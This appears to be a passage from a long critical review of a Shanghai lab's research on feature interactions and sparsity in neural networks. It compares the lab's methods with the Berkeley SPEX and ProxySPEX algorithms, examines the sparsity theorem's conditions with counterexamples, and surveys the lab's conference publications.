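The lab has also tried changing the network. *HarsanyiNet* describes a network in which every hidden unit behaves as an AND. A unit is active only if all the units feeding into it are active, so masking any input variable it depends on switches it off. The output is a weighted sum of the units, so each unit contributes to one known Harsanyi interaction. A single run therefore gives all the interactions and the exact Shapley values.

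This design works for more than a dozen variables. The version for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, has ten layers of units on a 16-by-16 grid, and the lab counts all the units at one position in a layer as one. It can therefore have at most 2,560 interactions among its 256 variables. But the design imposes this sparsity, so the limit is not evidence of how sparse ordinary networks are.

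The network correctly classified 89.34% of the CIFAR-10 photographs and 99.16% of the handwritten digits. The main comparison is with ShapNets, an earlier design for computing Shapley values in one run. The exact version of ShapNet, which allows interactions among only a few variables, scored 20.48% on CIFAR-10 and 40.18% on the digits. A deeper version reached 73.51% and 93.85%, but its Shapley values were no longer exact. Ordinary image networks had passed 95% on CIFAR-10 years before, so the design may still reduce accuracy somewhat. To check the Shapley values on images against the exact formula, the team had to sample 12 variables and leave the rest unmasked.

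HarsanyiNet's larger drawback is that it can't be used to explain other models. A company that wants to understand a language model it already uses would have to train a different model.

### How SPEX avoids trying every combination

Other researchers also compute interactions, but with a different algorithm. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from the University of California, Berkeley, assumes that only a few interactions matter and designs the masks to find them. It looks for Fourier terms, which are parities rather than ANDs.

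For a 1,000-word input, their procedure starts with eight imaginary switches. It assigns each word a random selection of switches and shows the network that word only when an odd number of them are on. Eight switches have 256 settings, so the researchers run the network 256 times. A Fourier transform of the 256 scores gives 256 totals, each the sum of the Fourier terms for one batch of possible interactions. If only about a hundred interactions are large, many batches will contain just one of them.

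Next, the team identifies the interaction by repeating the 256 runs with certain words flipped, so that they are visible where they were masked and masked where they were visible. An interaction's term changes sign if the interaction contains an odd number of flipped words. For example, flipping only "not" reverses the sign of the term for "not" and "good", while flipping both words leaves it unchanged. For a 1,000-word text, the team makes 55 such repeats, and the resulting string of signs is the interaction's signature. The team chooses which words to flip using an error-correcting code, which engineers use to recover messages from noisy channels. The code lets them decode the signature even when smaller interactions in the batch have corrupted some of the signs.

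They do all this with three different random assignments of words to switches. After decoding an interaction, they subtract it from its batch under each assignment. That may leave another large interaction alone in its batch, so they continue until they can't decode any more. The total is 3 × 56 × 256 = 43,008 runs, which would take 43 seconds at 1,000 runs a second.

The method has no advantage for short inputs. It uses 21,504 runs for 12 to 36 variables, but trying every combination takes fewer runs for up to 14 variables. The setting for the error-correcting code also roughly limits the search to interactions among five or fewer variables.

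Kang and colleagues tested it on 160 film reviews with DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, and on 100 examples from each of two question-answering datasets with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters. For DROP, which requires steps such as adding and counting, the variables were words. For HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles, they were sentences. Masking replaced a word or sentence with the token for unknown words. The accuracy below is the share of the variance in the model's output on 10,000 randomly masked versions that each explanation predicts:

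| Input | Average number of terms | SPEX | Best single-variable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Film reviews, 64–127 words | 118 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 77 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 36 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

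These explanations are useful but approximate. For the longest reviews, 29% of the variance remains unexplained, and the gain over a method without interactions is 12 percentage points. The random test masks also hide about half the input (nearly always 450 to 550 words of a 1,000-word review), so a good score is little direct evidence about complete reviews.

Two other results do concern complete inputs. Removing the variables that SPEX selected from a long input changed the output more than removing those selected by single-variable methods. The team also used SPEX to explain a Llama model's answers to a modified trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track and there is no reason to pull the lever. The model was right only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative effects to many words in an irrelevant last sentence about not having stretched, and deleting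 that sentence raised the accuracy to 20.8%. The shortened question is ordinary English, so the results from masked inputs correctly predicted the model's behaviour on a realistic input. This is a single case, but the Shanghai papers include no check of this kind.

SPEX was also compared with human judgement on HotpotQA, a dataset in which people labelled the sentences needed to answer each question. It recovered more of these sentences than two methods based on three-variable interactions. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-sentence interaction SPEX found consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences.

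### Trees as stand-ins for the network

Tens of thousands of runs are still a lot for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports similar accuracy with about a tenth as many runs. They run the model on random masks, train decision trees to predict its output, and extract the interactions from the trees. About 200 Fourier terms were enough to match the trees' accuracy on film reviews of 256 to 512 words and on images with captions.

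In their comparison, the original method, SPEX, was limited to 8·n·log₂n runs. It identified influential variables better than a simple linear model on only one of four tasks, because it had too few runs for the other three.

ProxySPEX relies on a pattern in the Fourier terms. When a large term contains several variables, the terms that leave out one of them are usually large too. In 20 samples drawn from two tasks, this was true of more than 80% of those terms on average. Zhang's lab could take some encouragement from this, since an AND of several variables has Fourier terms for every subset of those variables and would produce the same pattern, but so would other functions, including an OR.

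Butler and colleagues extract Fourier terms from the trees with an algorithm by Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause, who had applied sparse Fourier methods to computing Shapley values. If a function has few Fourier terms, the sum over all subsets in the Shapley formula reduces to a short sum over those terms. *SHAP values through General Fourier Representations* (2025) adds a bound on the error from dropping terms. If the shortened function stays close to the original on average, the Shapley-based values stay close too. The bound covers values for single variables, so it doesn't guarantee that a list of interactions is accurate.

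A parallel line of work started from game theory. SHAP-IQ, a method by Fabian Fumagalli and colleagues, estimates interactions from a random sample of masks, and the software package shapiq makes such methods available. Kang and colleagues, a rival group, put SHAP-IQ's limit at about 20 variables. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), which Fumagalli co-wrote, also criticizes SHAP-IQ, calling it inaccurate. It describes a later version based on regression as accurate but needing too many model runs.

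Thies and colleagues' own method, ProxySHAP, also trains trees to imitate the network, then uses the same runs to estimate and correct the trees' errors. Across 54 datasets, they report lower errors than ProxySPEX with few runs and lower errors than the regression method with many. For interactions of k variables among n, the correction needs many more than n^(k−1) runs, or well over 10,000 for triples among 100 variables. They recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 variables. Without the correction, ProxySHAP explains the trees exactly but the network only approximately.

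### What carries over to the Shanghai program

Kang and colleagues cite three of the lab's papers in support of sparsity. They cite the 2023 paper on proving sparsity for the observation that a few interactions often drive a language model's output. They cite the other two, the paper on absence states and a later one on how networks learn interactions, as theoretical studies of sparse interactions. They don't dispute the proofs or test whether the proofs' conditions hold, and they don't compare SPEX with the lab's AND-OR method. Butler and colleagues cite work by Ren and colleagues, probably the same lab, for the claim that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, have sparse Fourier terms.

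The Berkeley team took its starting assumption partly from Zhang's lab in Shanghai, but it ran independent experiments with its own code and different inputs. If the assumption had been badly wrong, the explanations would have poorly predicted the network's output on new masks. For reviews of over 1,000 words, about 80 terms can predict 71% of the variance. This is good evidence that the network's response to masking has a simple structure, at a scale Zhang's lab has never tried.

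The evidence is weaker at the lengths the lab does study. For reviews of 8 to 15 words, SPEX used 370 terms, on average 37% of all possible ones. SPEX doesn't apply the lab's 5% threshold, so many of these terms may have been tiny, and the result neither contradicts nor confirms the lab's counts. The HotpotQA results give better support, since about 1% of the possible terms predicted 87% of the variance for inputs of 8 to 15 sentences.

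None of this directly yields accurate Harsanyi interactions for long inputs. Some of the Berkeley team had earlier designed an algorithm to find Harsanyi interactions, and Kang and colleagues say that it fails in practice because the formula amplifies noise, as Chen and colleagues in Zhang's lab also found. One can convert Fourier terms F(T) into Harsanyi interactions with

I(S) = (−2)^|S| · Σ F(T), with the sum running over every T that contains S,

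where a term's sign depends on how many of its variables are visible. But an error of 0.01 in one Fourier term becomes 0.32 in an interaction among five words, and the errors in all the larger sets add to it. An explanation that predicts half-masked text well could still give a poor list of ANDs. ProxySHAP's tree formula also covers Harsanyi interactions, which offers another route, though Thies and colleagues concentrate on Shapley and Banzhaf interactions. Those average a group's joint effect over many selections of visible words, instead of measuring it with all other words masked, and random sampling suits averages much better.

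The computational objection is therefore strong against the lab's exact procedure but fairly weak against interaction-based explanation in general. The lab's 2026 papers apply that procedure to larger models rather than longer inputs. Zhang and colleagues explain language models with up to 14 billion parameters, including Phi-4 and several versions of Qwen2.5, but still select the phrases by hand. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that the strongest 3% or 5% of interactions reproduce a language model's output on all 2^n masked prompts with little error. For ten variables, 3% would be about 31 interactions, but this test is possible only because n is small enough to run the model on every masked prompt.

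With the newer algorithms, the lab could check what its selection of variables leaves out. It could run ProxySPEX on a prompt with every word as a variable, then use the result to predict the interactions among its ten chosen phrases when the other words are left visible. If the predictions matched the exactly computed interactions, the lab could use the ProxySPEX result to see which patterns involving the other words had been merged into the interactions among the ten phrases.

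## Do the sparsity proofs hold for real networks?

The lab's experiments cover about a dozen variables at a time, but its claim about sparsity is much broader. In the 2023 paper on proving sparsity, published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024, Ren and colleagues set out conditions under which a network should have few salient interactions. They consider these conditions common and suggest that sparsity "might be a universal phenomenon" among well-trained models. A sound proof would be most useful for inputs such as long texts, where nobody can compute all the interactions.

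### The theorem

The theorem concerns one network and one input with n variables. As before, u(S) is the score with only the variables in S visible, minus the fully masked score. Let ū(m) be the average of u(S) over all sets of m variables. The three conditions are:

- Order limit: no interaction has more than M variables, so I(S) = 0 whenever |S| > M.
- Monotonicity: the average score never falls as more variables become visible, so ū(m′) ≤ ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m.
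- Confidence floor: for some positive number p, ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m.

The exponent p limits how much masking can lower the network's average score. With half the variables visible, that score must be at least 50% of its full value if p is 1, 35% if p is 1.5, and 0.1% if p is 10.

Now let A(k) be the sum of all interactions of order k, with their signs. Ren and colleagues derive the form

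A(k) = ū(1) · (λ(k) · n^(p+δ) + lower powers of n),

where λ(k) lies between −1 and 1 and δ is a correction to the exponent. If R(k) is the number of interactions of order k with a strength of at least τ, their bound is

R(k) ≤ |A(k)| / (τ · |η(k)|).

The hope is that A(k) grows like a modest power of n, the number of variables. The number of possible interactions doubles with each added variable. With n = 20 and p + δ = 1.5, n^(p + δ) is about 89, while there are more than a million possible interactions.

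The cancellation factor η(k) is A(k) divided by the sum of the absolute values of the order-k interactions. If four pairs have interactions of 4, −3, 1 and −1, the sum is 1 and the absolute values add up to 9, so η is 1/9. The sum alone would understate the pairs' strength, so the bound is divided by η, which makes it nine times as large. If the interactions cancelled completely, η would be zero and there would be no bound. Ren and colleagues treat near-complete cancellation as a separate case. They argue that the count is still far below the number possible unless η is exponentially small, but they do not prove that η stays above that level.

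### How much the proof constrains a network

The derivation starts from an identity that follows from universal matching and holds for any table of scores:

ū(m) = Σ [C(m,k) / C(n,k)] · A(k), with the sum running over the orders k from 1 to m,

where C(m,k) is the number of ways to choose k variables from m. The appendix then divides A(k) by ū(1) and writes the result in base n. For ten variables, this is ordinary decimal notation. If A(k) is 252 times ū(1), it becomes 2·10² + 5·10 + 2. Every number can be written this way, so the step adds no information about the network. Ren and colleagues next merge the highest powers into the single term λ(k) · n^(p+δ) and choose δ to make it fit. Theorem 2 therefore constrains the network only through its upper limit on δ.

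That limit comes from monotonicity and the confidence floor, which keep every average between 0 and n^p · ū(1). But each average mixes several orders, and a large positive total at one order can offset a large negative total at the next. The formula for the limit divides by a weighted sum of the λ(k), and the proof shows only that this sum is not zero. If the orders nearly cancel, the sum is close to zero and δ can be large.

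An invented network with ten variables meets the proofs' conditions, but its interactions are not sparse. Its score is 0 with everything masked, 1 with one to five variables visible, and 1 + 1/126 with six or more. The average never falls, the confidence floor holds for any p above about 0.04, and the order limit holds with M = 9 because the single interaction of order ten is zero. Yet each of the other 1,022 interactions has more than half the strength of the strongest one. Interactions of the same order are all equal, so none cancel within an order, but cancellation between odd and even orders lets p + δ reach about 2.4. With τ at 5% of the strongest interaction, the bound for order five is 5,040 salient interactions, although only 252 sets of five variables exist.

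This network is almost an OR of its ten variables. Ren and colleagues name such ORs as an exception because they break the order limit, but changing this network's scores by less than 1% brings it within the limit and leaves the list of interactions almost as long as before. A small M would be more restrictive. With M = 3, ten variables have at most 175 interactions, but most of the sparsity would then come from the assumption itself.

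Conditions on averages also don't determine the individual scores. Ten variables have 252 masked versions with exactly five variables visible. Adding a different amount to each of those 252 scores, with the amounts summing to zero, leaves every average and the interaction of order ten unchanged, so a network that met all three conditions still meets them. But up to 637 interactions of orders five to nine change, and a short list of interactions can become a long one. Only η reflects this change in the theorem.

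So η carries most of the weight, and it depends on the quantity that the proof is supposed to limit. Dividing |A(k)| by |η(k)| gives back the total strength of the order-k interactions. The bound therefore amounts to

R(k) ≤ total strength of the order-k interactions / τ,

which is true of any list of numbers. A shopping bill of 100 yuan can't contain more than 20 items that cost at least 5 yuan each. To obtain sparsity from this, one needs a separate reason why the total strength is small, and the three conditions do not provide one.

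Ren and colleagues claim that their theory guarantees sparsity on common tasks without the need to compute the interactions. To check monotonicity and estimate p, they propose sampling some masks of each size instead of running all 2^n, but they offer no such shortcut for η.

They also argue that sparsity implies transfer between inputs. If each input activated different interactions, they reason, the total number in the network would be extremely large. But the theorem limits only the number for each input, not the total over all inputs. A network that had memorised its examples could have thirty interactions for each, with little overlap. The evidence for transfer therefore still comes from Li and Zhang's experiments.

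### The conditions in practice

Ren and colleagues first state the order limit as an assumption that the network has no derivatives above order M. This doesn't suit networks built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Such a network consists of linear pieces joined at kinks, so it has no useful high-order derivatives. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest finite differences as a substitute. They then point out that the proof needs only the weaker assumption that the high-order interactions are zero.

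The weaker assumption does not follow from the shape of a ReLU network. For example, a unit could add up ten variables, each 1 if visible and 0 if masked, subtract 9, and output the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. It would output 1 only when all ten variables are visible, which is a single interaction of order ten, even though its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist.

Ren and colleagues tested the assumption on OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B, with the question-answering passages and ten masked words described earlier. They report that high-order interactions were usually close to zero. But for this test they used the AND-OR search and removed fitted "noise" from the scores. Both steps minimize the total size of the interactions, so they may have removed some of the high-order effects the test was meant to detect.

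In their calculation of the bound, they set M to 9. With ten variables, that excludes one interaction out of 1,024, the one among all ten. Even this mild version may not always hold. The paper gives two averages for the number of salient interactions in each model, apparently for the same sentences, one with all orders and one with orders up to nine only:

| Model | Sentences with monotonicity | Salient interactions, all orders | Salient interactions, orders 1–9 | Bound |
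|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.87% | 29.06 | 28.73 | 197.84 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.52% | 50.71 | 50.53 | 293.20 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.46% | 30.16 | 30.13 | 184.23 |

If both averages used the same sentences and thresholds, the gap between them is the share of sentences in which the excluded interaction was salient. That share would be about a third for OPT-1.3B, 18% for LLaMA-7B and 3% for Aquila-7B.

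Monotonicity is easier to test, and it held for most sentences, but the way the team chose the sentences made this result more likely. They had discarded sentences on which masking had little effect, so the average output was certain to be higher with no words masked than with all of them masked. They also dropped sentences for which the model predicted a word such as "the". Monotonicity could hold for a smaller share of ordinary sentences.

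Negation shows how a sensible network can fail the condition. In the "not good" example, the score is the log odds of the correct class, negative sentiment. The average score falls from 0 with both words masked to −1 with one visible, then rises to 1.5 with both visible. The word "good" alone misleads the network, as it would a person. Ren and colleagues reply that averages over many masked versions are much more stable than single scores, which is a fair point for longer inputs. Their worked example is less helpful because it is a sum of ANDs with positive weights, so it could not have failed the condition.

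Sentences without monotonicity averaged 42.67 salient interactions on OPT-1.3B, 79.71 on LLaMA-7B and 65.94 on Aquila-7B, between 1.5 and 2.2 times as many as sentences with it. These are still less than 8% of the possible interactions. Monotonicity therefore goes along with sparsity, but something else must explain why interactions are also fairly sparse in sentences that don't meet the theorem's condition. Ren and colleagues attribute the failures of monotonicity to language models that have not fully converged, and restrict the theory to well-trained networks. That makes it hard to find a counterexample, since failing the condition can count as a sign of poor training.

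The confidence floor rules out little unless p is fixed. If the average score is positive with one variable visible and never falls as more are revealed, some value of p always satisfies the floor. The team measured p at about 0.9 to 1.5 on the three language models and concedes that it can't guarantee small values for other networks. It considers the theory complete without that guarantee because it aimed to identify conditions for sparsity rather than prove that every network meets them.

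To find a case with a large p, the team trained a small three-layer network to classify sequences of ten binary digits by whether they contain an odd or even number of ones. The network reached 100% accuracy on its 1,000 training sequences, and p was about 9.9 to 19.7. This fits the theory, but the team reported only p, not the number of interactions.

### Counts, bounds and the threshold

The bounds in the table are about six to seven times the actual counts, though for a five-layer network on the television news data the bound was roughly four times the count (229.11 against 54.42). Calculating the bounds requires η, and calculating η requires every interaction, so researchers can already get the exact count by the time they have a bound. Even a loose bound could be useful if researchers could calculate it in advance.

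The bounds are more useful as measurements. If the team put measured values into its formula, as η requires, a bound of 198 with a 5% threshold means that all the interactions together had 9.9 times the strength of the strongest one. For ten variables, the bound can range from 20, for a single interaction, to 20,440, for 1,022 equal ones, and the language models are close to the bottom of that range. This is good evidence of sparsity, but it comes from the experiment rather than the proof.

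The number of salient interactions varied widely between sentences, which the averages don't show. For OPT-1.3B, the mean was 28.73 and the standard deviation was 52.37. Since a count can't be negative, at least one sentence must have had more than 120 salient interactions.

The team used only AND interactions here, but even these counts are not plain Harsanyi counts because the team kept the fitted noise correction. This correction can move each masked score by up to 4% of the gap between the scores for the complete and fully masked inputs. An interaction among five variables adds and subtracts 32 scores, so the correction could change it by up to 1.28 times that gap. Each correction affects many interactions at once, which limits the search's ability to remove particular ones. The counts show that a table of scores close to the network's own has few salient interactions, which is a slightly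 weaker claim than sparsity in the network's exact scores.

The number of salient interactions also depends on the salience threshold. Ren and colleagues set it at 5% of the strongest interaction for the language models and 10% for the television news network, so the two sets of counts are not comparable. A relative threshold can also exclude many moderate interactions when one is very strong. If the strongest has a strength of 20 and 500 others have 0.9 each, only the strongest counts as salient, and the list omits effects with a total strength of 450.

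In an appendix, they defend the threshold by arguing that most interactions below it are exactly zero, because each is a sum of many scores with alternating signs, which should either cancel completely or leave a considerable value. But in the main text they describe the strengths below the threshold as falling roughly exponentially, which means they shrink gradually. The exponential decline is the better defence. If 30 interactions were salient at a threshold of 5%, about 23 would be salient at 10% and 46 at 1%, so the list would stay short at any of these settings.

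### The exceptions

Ren and colleagues list five situations in which interactions may not be sparse. One is random noise in the output, which the Harsanyi formula amplifies, as Chen and colleagues also found. The others are a score that depends only on whether the number of visible variables is odd or even, the related task of judging the parity of a binary sequence, a periodic function such as sine, and an OR among many variables. Their example of an OR is a network that recognises the sky from any one of several blue patches.

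Simple versions with ten variables show how far these functions depart from sparsity. For the sine, each visible variable adds a quarter of a full cycle. The last row is the invented network from above:

| Function | Salient interactions out of 1,023 | Conditions it breaks, with M = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 for an odd number visible, −1 for an even number | 386 | all three |
| Sine of a quarter cycle per visible variable | 758 | all three |
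| OR of all ten variables | 1,023 | order limit |
| OR with a small rise at six visible variables | 1,022 | none |

Whether the sine is an exception depends on how far masking moves the input along the wave. If each variable adds only 0.1 radians, the score rises almost in a straight line and has ten salient interactions, all of order 1.

Parity tasks are rare in ordinary classification, so Ren and colleagues can reasonably set them aside. ORs are a more serious problem, because natural inputs are full of redundant evidence. Any one of several patches of sky, rude words in a message or views of the same wheel may be enough to reach the same conclusion. The Harsanyi formula turns an OR of ten variables into 1,023 terms, each equal to 1 or −1. Ren and colleagues answer that people would regard the sky as one concept, so a researcher can separate the OR from the output and explain the rest with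 ANDs.

The AND-OR method replaces the 1,023 terms with a single interaction. This fixes the explanation, because that interaction reproduces all 1,024 scores exactly.

Extending the theorem to OR interactions is harder. Chen and colleagues argue that an OR interaction is an AND interaction with the masked and visible states swapped, so the proof for ANDs also covers ORs. Monotonicity still holds after the swap, but the order limit then requires that there are no high-order OR interactions, which excludes the ten-patch sky that motivated the extension. The confidence floor now requires that hiding a few variables reduces confidence by at least a certain share of the reduction from hiding many, but a network with redundant evidence may lose no confidence until the last patch is hidden.

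Later papers also apply the theorem where its conditions may not hold. The three conditions concern the network's score, but the current method computes interactions on two fitted parts of that score. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* applies the theorem to the AND part and infers the same result for the OR part. But a score that rises steadily can be split into two parts that don't rise steadily, and the paper's proof does not verify the conditions for each part separately.

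### Does fitting the split create the sparsity?

The AND-OR search minimises the total size of all interactions, so a critic can fairly object that the search itself produces some of the sparsity. For ten variables, it can use about 2,000 AND and OR effects to match 1,024 scores. With about twice as many unknowns as equations, there are infinitely many exact solutions, and the search selects one that favours the lab's claim.

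But the search can't make every table of scores look simple. Minimizing total size under constraints of this kind generally yields up to as many non-zero terms as there are scores to match. For scores without any structure, that would be close to 1,024 terms, and hundreds of them would probably be salient. Zhang and colleagues found fewer than 80 salient interactions on average in every network. The 100 strongest interactions, with a constant added, explained 99.7% of the variance in the scores. No search could achieve these results unless the scores had a great deal of structure.

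The lists are also short when they contain only ANDs. The three language models averaged 29 to 51 salient interactions, and Li and Zhang found similarly short lists in other networks. So the split probably shortens lists that were already fairly short. The split has more influence on which interactions appear than on how many, as the small overlap between Chen and colleagues' two runs showed. Zhang and colleagues now describe their method as projecting the network's patterns onto the space of interactions, and accept that other representations are possible.

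A control experiment could separate the contributions of the search, the theorem's conditions and the network. The lab could shuffle the scores in a real table among masked inputs with the same number of visible variables. This would preserve every average, monotonicity, p and, under the plain Harsanyi formula, the interaction of order ten. If the shuffled table gave a much longer list, the sparsity must come from structure in the network that the conditions don't capture. If the list stayed short, the search or the averages would be responsible. The experiment needs no new runs of the network, but none of the lab's sparsity papers discussed here includes it.

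### Later proofs and larger models

Some of the lab's later work treats the theorem more cautiously. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024), which tracks interactions from layer to layer, calls sparsity "partially proven" and states that it is still a challenge to check strictly whether a real network meets the theorem's conditions. Lou and colleagues call sparsity an assumption of their analysis and cite the theorem to support it.

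In their 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues replace the proof. They keep monotonicity but drop the order limit and the confidence floor. In their place they require smoothness, meaning that the gain from making one more variable visible can't change abruptly:

|ū(m+2) − 2ū(m+1) + ū(m)| ≤ C/n, for some constant C.

This is an improvement, because both conditions can be checked from a handful of averages, and ORs are part of the explanation from the start. The new bound on the number of salient interactions is

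U = B / (η · ε),

where ε is both the threshold and the permitted matching error. B, which the paper calls M, is the smallest total that the sums of AND and OR interactions at each order can have while still matching the averages. The factor η again measures cancellation, now over all orders together.

The two weaknesses of the older theorem remain in a milder form. Zhang and colleagues measure η rather than derive it, and find a mean of 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image networks. It exceeded 0.1 for over 96.6% of the language samples and over 86.9% of the images. Cancellation may therefore make the bound at least ten times as large as B/ε for as many as one image in eight. These figures are reassuring about the networks tested, but measuring η still requires computing the interactions.

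B is not a fixed limit for all networks either. The team drew 10,000 random sequences of averages for each setting and reported the value that B stayed below in 95% of them. This simulation shows that B is usually small for random sequences that meet the conditions, but it leaves out the worst 5%. B is also a minimum, so the interactions that the search extracts can have larger totals by order than B, but not smaller ones. If the totals are larger, the bound needs a further argument.

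Zhang and colleagues report that both conditions hold for most inputs. For image networks, however, they checked the conditions on 13 variables rather than the ten blocks they used for the counts. They formed these variables by pairing neighbouring blocks to cover the whole feature map, and ran all 8,192 masked versions.

The experiments extend to newer models more convincingly than the theory does. Across five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues found that sparsity stayed roughly stable, so it does not seem to be limited to small models. Lou and colleagues found the same steep decline in interaction strength in about a dozen models, including Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B, on financial and encyclopedic text. In their 2026 pruning study, Li and colleagues pooled the interactions from 100 inputs and typically found no more than 5,000 salient ones, or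 about 50 per input. All three papers use the AND-OR search, so none tests plain Harsanyi sparsity on a recent language model.

The older paper has some evidence on how units and architecture affect sparsity. Ren and colleagues enlarged the image regions on handwritten digits from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 pixels, and the interactions stayed sparse. They also found relatively sparse interactions in LSTMs, an older type of language network that reads words one at a time. Neither test substantially increases the number of variables. The theorem's central prediction is that the count grows like a power of n. Testing it would mean explaining the same inputs with, say, 8, 12 and 16 variables and comparing the counts.

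Independent work on the theorem is scarce. In April 2026, a speaker presented the paper by Ren and colleagues at a Seoul National University seminar. The slides list empirical evidence, heuristic reasoning and precedent in earlier research as the support for the order limit, and contain no new experiments. No outside group seems to have published a replication of the language-model tests, although Ren and colleagues released their code. The closest independent support is the Berkeley team's work on SPEX, which found sparse structure in much longer inputs but did not test the theorem's conditions.

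## The record at conferences and in citations

Hardly anyone outside Shanghai has tested the sparsity theorem, but conference reviewers have regularly accepted the lab's work on interactions. Between 2021 and 2025, the lab published at least 18 papers on the subject at six leading conferences: NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in machine learning, CVPR and ICCV in computer vision, and AAAI in artificial intelligence generally.

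One of the 18, *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* by Deng, Ren and colleagues, was an oral presentation at ICLR 2022. Two of the latest are about what happens to interactions during training: *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* by Ren, Zhang and colleagues, and *Monitoring Primitive Interactions During the Training of DNNs* by Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025). The table draws on the publication list of the Lab for Interpretability and Theory-Driven Deep Learning, the conferences' pages and the reading list of a seminar in Seoul. It gives the form of presentation where the conference pages confirm it.

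| Conference | Papers on interactions |
|---|---|
| AAAI 2021 | *Interpreting Multivariate Shapley Interactions in DNNs*; *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models* |
| ICLR 2021 | *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View*; *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* |
| ICCV 2021 | *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks* |
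| NeurIPS 2021 | *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* |
| ICLR 2022 | *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (oral) |
| ICLR 2023 | *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values on a DNN?* (poster) |
| CVPR 2023 | *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (poster) |
| ICML 2023 | *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (poster); *HarsanyiNet*; *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts* |
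| AAAI 2024 | *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* |
| ICLR 2024 | Ren and colleagues on proving sparsity (poster); *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* |
| NeurIPS 2024 | *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (poster) |
| AAAI 2025 | *Monitoring Primitive Interactions During the Training of DNNs* |
| ICML 2025 | *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* |

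An oral slot is a distinction because few papers receive one. ICLR (2022) received 3,391 submissions and accepted 1,095, but chose only 55 for oral presentation, about one submission in 62. Most accepted papers are presented as posters. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2024 Venue Overview*, an unofficial count, lists 7,304 submissions and 2,260 acceptances, of which 1,807 were plain posters.

### The paper with the highest honour

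The oral paper does not use the Harsanyi interaction. Deng and colleagues take two image patches, i and j, and measure how much more i adds to the score when j is visible than when it is masked. They average this over contexts S that contain exactly m other visible patches:

I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j) = average of [u(S ∪ {i, j}) − u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S ∪ {j}) + u(S)], over all S with m patches.

In this paper, "order" means m, the size of the context. Deng and colleagues found strong interactions when very few or nearly all of the other patches were visible, and weak ones in between. They call this the representation bottleneck. They argue that the training signal for an order shrinks as the number of possible contexts grows, and that medium-sized contexts far outnumber very small or very large ones. They also designed training penalties that push a network towards or away from chosen orders. The resulting networks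 reached similar accuracy, but those that relied on high orders were easier to mislead with adversarial attacks.

The result in the oral paper, the lab's most honoured, is interesting, but it isn't evidence that Harsanyi interactions are sparse, which is the claim that matters most to the later program. Suppose a network has a single interaction, an AND of strength 3.5 between two patches. Then I⁽ᵐ⁾ for that pair is 3.5 at every order, since the other patches make no difference. A strong "high-order" interaction in the paper can therefore come from a simple pair.

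### What acceptance certifies

At ICLR in 2022, every submission had at least three reviews, and no reviewer handled more than three papers. In 2024, reviewers scored soundness, contribution and presentation, and gave an overall rating and their confidence in it. Acceptance means a few specialists found a paper sound and interesting enough to present. Reviewers don't normally repeat the experiments. The 2024 theorem passed review even though its bound depends on the total strength of the interactions it is supposed to limit.

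The lab's writing is sometimes more cautious outside its abstracts. In their AAAI 2025 paper, Ren and colleagues describe the theorem's conditions as "difficult to examine in real DNNs" and check sparsity by experiment instead. On the lab's website, Zhang's students Xin Wang and Jie Ren introduce their ICLR 2021 paper on why an attack designed for one network often misleads another. They write that they investigated the nature of this effect, "though not very rigorously".

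Still, 18 acceptances at six conferences are hard to attribute to one lucky assignment of reviewers or one friendly committee. They also show that the work has not been confined to Chinese-language journals.

Publication could be slow. Ren and colleagues posted the first version of their sparse-concepts paper in November 2021 and the sixth in April 2023, shortly before it appeared at CVPR. The lab's list includes a paper by the same five people titled *Towards Axiomatic, Hierarchical, and Symbolic Explanation for Deep Models*, which looks like an earlier name for it. If so, the emphasis moved from axioms to sparsity. It is unclear from the dates whether another conference rejected the paper first.

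Zhang was well established before his work on interactions. His 2018 paper with Ying Nian Wu and Song-Chun Zhu, *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained each high-level filter of an image network to respond to one part of an object, and CVPR selected it for a spotlight presentation. That same year, his survey with Zhu on visual interpretability won a best-paper award from its journal. Zhang recalls on the lab's website that he had been "repeatedly discouraged" by a field focused on higher prediction scores.

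### The 2021 workshop

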